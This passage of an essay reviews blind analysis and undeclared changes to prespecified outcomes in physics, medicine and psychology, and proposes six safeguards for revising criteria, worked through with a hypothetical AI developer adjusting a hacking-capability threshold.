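*Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, by Klein and Roodman, describes a simpler case. In 1985 physicists at the University of California, Irvine, tested Newton's law of gravity by measuring how strongly nearby weights twisted a delicate balance. They wanted to detect departures from the law as small as one part in 10,000, which required the exact mass of a 43-gram weight. Someone outside the team knew the exact mass, but the team knew it only to within 1%, an uncertainty a hundred times larger than the smallest departure they wanted to detect.

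The physicists could discard bad data and correct errors as usual, but they couldn't tell whether a correction brought their answer closer to Newton's. They entered the true mass only after they had finished. Later they improved the analysis and published both the original and improved results.

They worried that they would stop looking for errors once the answer looked right. Small biases can also add up. Klein and Roodman calculate that if physicists filter 2,500 events through ten selection rules, each biased by 1% towards the signal they want, they can produce an apparent signal that chance alone would produce about once in 700 tries.

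Blind analysis allows corrections after the result is known. If a mistake becomes obvious at that point, physicists should fix it and say which changes they made after seeing the result.

### How often researchers depart from their plans

Written rules don't guarantee that people follow them. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes specified before each trial began with those reported in the published article. A change counted against a trial only if the article didn't declare it.

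By that standard, 58 trials (87%) had discrepancies. This figure overstates the problem, because one missing minor outcome was enough for a trial to count. Thirteen trials (19%) failed to report a primary outcome, which is meant to decide whether the treatment worked. But researchers also left out 45% of their planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new ones without saying they were new.

The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials:

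| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

All five journals were listed as endorsing the CONSORT reporting guidelines, which require researchers to declare such changes. The *New England Journal of Medicine* denied that it had ever required authors to comply, and said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. This comparison had taken the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial. The editors of *Annals* argued that a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor one, and that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship". They were right that a planned outcome can be poor, but COMPare's letters objected only to undeclared changes.

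In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues analysed the replies from 20 of the research teams. One team, which had tested blood pressure drugs, replied that it had listed all its outcomes before anyone broke the blind. CONSORT requires researchers to declare any change made after the trial starts, even if they make it while still blinded. If the team chose its outcomes blind, it couldn't have tailored them to the results, but a reader who found an unexplained change couldn't tell whether it had been made blind.

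COMPare didn't investigate whether the switches made treatments look better. Eight earlier studies had done so and found that switching favoured statistically significant results in half the trials.

Psychologists who preregister their plans often depart from them too. *Comparing Dream to Reality* (Claesen et al., 2021) examined 27 studies published in *Psychological Science* with a preregistration badge. Only two had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure, 15 disclosed some and nine disclosed none. These researchers were early adopters at a single journal, and practice may have improved since.

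### Six safeguards

The experience of these fields suggests six safeguards for anyone making a late revision:

1. Say in advance when and how the rules may change.
2. Let people who don't know whom the change will help decide on it.
3. Publish the reason and the date.
4. Report the result under both the old rule and the new one.
5. Have someone independent approve the change.
6. Apply it only to later cases.

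Exam boards already follow rules set in advance when they decide grade boundaries. The best evidence that such rules matter comes from Kaplan and Irvin (2015), who looked at large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had begun to register their main outcomes publicly, only 2 of 25 did. Some of the fall may have other causes, such as better existing treatments that were harder to improve on.

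Planning for changes takes work, and drug companies complain that they have to do more to justify an adaptive trial than a fixed one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). An evaluator can get around an advance rule by wording it so loosely that it permits anything, as the Australian sports minister's office did with "emerging issues", or by having more than one plan. One trial that COMPare checked had three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol.

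Some experimental evidence supports blind revision. Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers (2023) compared 120 research teams answering the same questions from the same data. Teams that developed their analysis on an altered version of the data departed from their plans less often than teams that preregistered, and took about as long. This fits the earlier experiments in which people showed less bias when they committed to their criteria first.

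Blinding needs at least two people, as Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* explains, one to hide the results and another to plan the analysis. It can also hide something important. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist whose team concentrated so hard on removing unwanted events that it missed a signal it could have seen on the first day. The hidden information can also leak. ACRO and TransCelerate's *Safeguard Blinding in Data Governance* (2025) warns that reports from the software used to manage trial treatments may reveal who received which treatment, because the wrong people have access or are on the email list.

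Publishing the reason for a change and its date doesn't seem to deter people much, judging by COMPare, but it does make checking possible. COMPare found 756 discrepancies using dated public records, and later learned that it had been wrong about only two. Disclosure puts honest evaluators at a disadvantage, because they invite a challenge they could have avoided by staying silent. A less honest evaluator can disclose only the harmless changes, or give a reason too vague to check.

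If an evaluator reports results under both the old and new rules, anyone can see whether the change affected the outcome. METR did this when it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, people can then quote whichever figure they like. The old result may also be unreliable if the evaluators scored with the new rule in mind, as the Irish committee may have done. Nobody seems to have tested whether seeing both results makes losers more willing to accept the new one.

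The evidence on independent approval is mixed. Large trials commonly have monitoring committees, but the medical journals were also independent of the researchers, and most of the articles they approved contained undeclared changes. A reviewer needs time, access to the evidence and the power to refuse a change. Such a review costs money and causes delay, and few organisations are qualified to review AI models. The evaluator may also pick a friendly reviewer or show the reviewer only its preferred version of the change.

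Applying a change only to later cases removes most of the temptation. If the payroll panel lowers the pass mark only for its next contract, the change can't save the incumbent this time. This safeguard follows from simple logic and doesn't depend on anyone being honest. But it has the most serious drawback of these safeguards. The evaluator must knowingly apply a bad rule to the present case unless it can cancel and start again, as a public buyer often can. For AI models, the safeguard should cover only changes that loosen a rule, since delaying a stricter one could be dangerous.

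A developer can evade a rule that new criteria apply only to later cases by making the change early. Such a rule would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, for example.

### A revised threshold, step by step

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that completes at least half of 40 hacking tasks, and its new model completes 22. An engineer, puzzled by the high score, finds that six of the tasks leave the password in a file that any model can open. Half of the other 34 tasks is 17, and adding the six flawed tasks makes 23. The engineer proposes raising the threshold from 20 to 23, which would mean the new model doesn't need the stronger safeguards.

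The engineer is right about the six tasks, but found them by asking why the score was so high. The developer's framework had said in advance that if one task proved faulty, outsiders would check all of them before the threshold changed. The developer therefore sends all 40 tasks to security testers who don't know which ones the model completed, and asks them to report any fault that makes a task too easy or too hard. The testers confirm that the six tasks are too easy and find four others that nobody could complete because a server was set up wrongly.

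| Threshold | How the developer gets it | The model's score of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Half of all 40 tasks | Reaches it |
| 23 | Half of 34 tasks, plus 6 giveaways | Misses it |
| 21 | Half of the 30 sound tasks, plus 6 giveaways | Reaches it |

The developer publishes the ten faulty tasks, along with the dates of the test, the engineer's discovery and the change. It reports that the model reached both the old threshold of 20 and the new one of 21. An outside auditor confirms that the testers hadn't seen the results and approves the change. The new threshold takes effect with the next model, and the current model gets the stronger safeguards.

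Here the last step has no downside, because both rules lead to the same decision. If the testers had found only one impossible task, the new threshold would have been 23 (half of 33, plus six, rounded up), and the two rules would have led to different decisions. The developer would then have had to add safeguards it had good reason to think unnecessary. It might not have wasted much, since its next model would probably be more capable and might need them anyway.

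### When everyone already knows the score

Blinding is impossible if everyone who could decide on the change has seen the result. Blinding is also weaker when there is only one candidate, because raising a danger threshold can only help the developer, whatever its model scored.

In the KTeV physics experiment, a computer added a secret number to the result and randomly chose whether to reverse its sign, so the team couldn't tell whether a correction had moved the true answer up or down. They had to reveal the sign early to finish checking for errors. An AI developer can't disguise a higher threshold this way, but it can ask testers to judge each task separately without telling them how their answers will affect the score.

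If no rule for changing the criteria was written before the test, an AI developer can still publish its reasons, report the results under both the old and new criteria, seek independent approval and apply the change only to later models. Waiting for later models does the most to prevent bias, because the developer gains nothing from the change now. Reporting both results does more to reduce suspicion, because outsiders can see what difference the change made. Independent approval also matters more than usual because, unlike in procurement, there is no losing bidder to examine the decision.

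The developer could also repair the faulty tasks and commit to a threshold before testing the model again on new tasks. Nobody would know the new score in advance, although the developer would have a good idea of what to expect.

Sometimes there is no old rule. OpenAI had no earlier safeguards to apply to Astra, so it couldn't report the outcome under both the old and new rules or wait until a later model to apply the new ones. It could still explain its choices and have someone independent approve them. It could also have asked outside security experts to draft the safeguards without telling them how much each would cost or how long it would delay the release.
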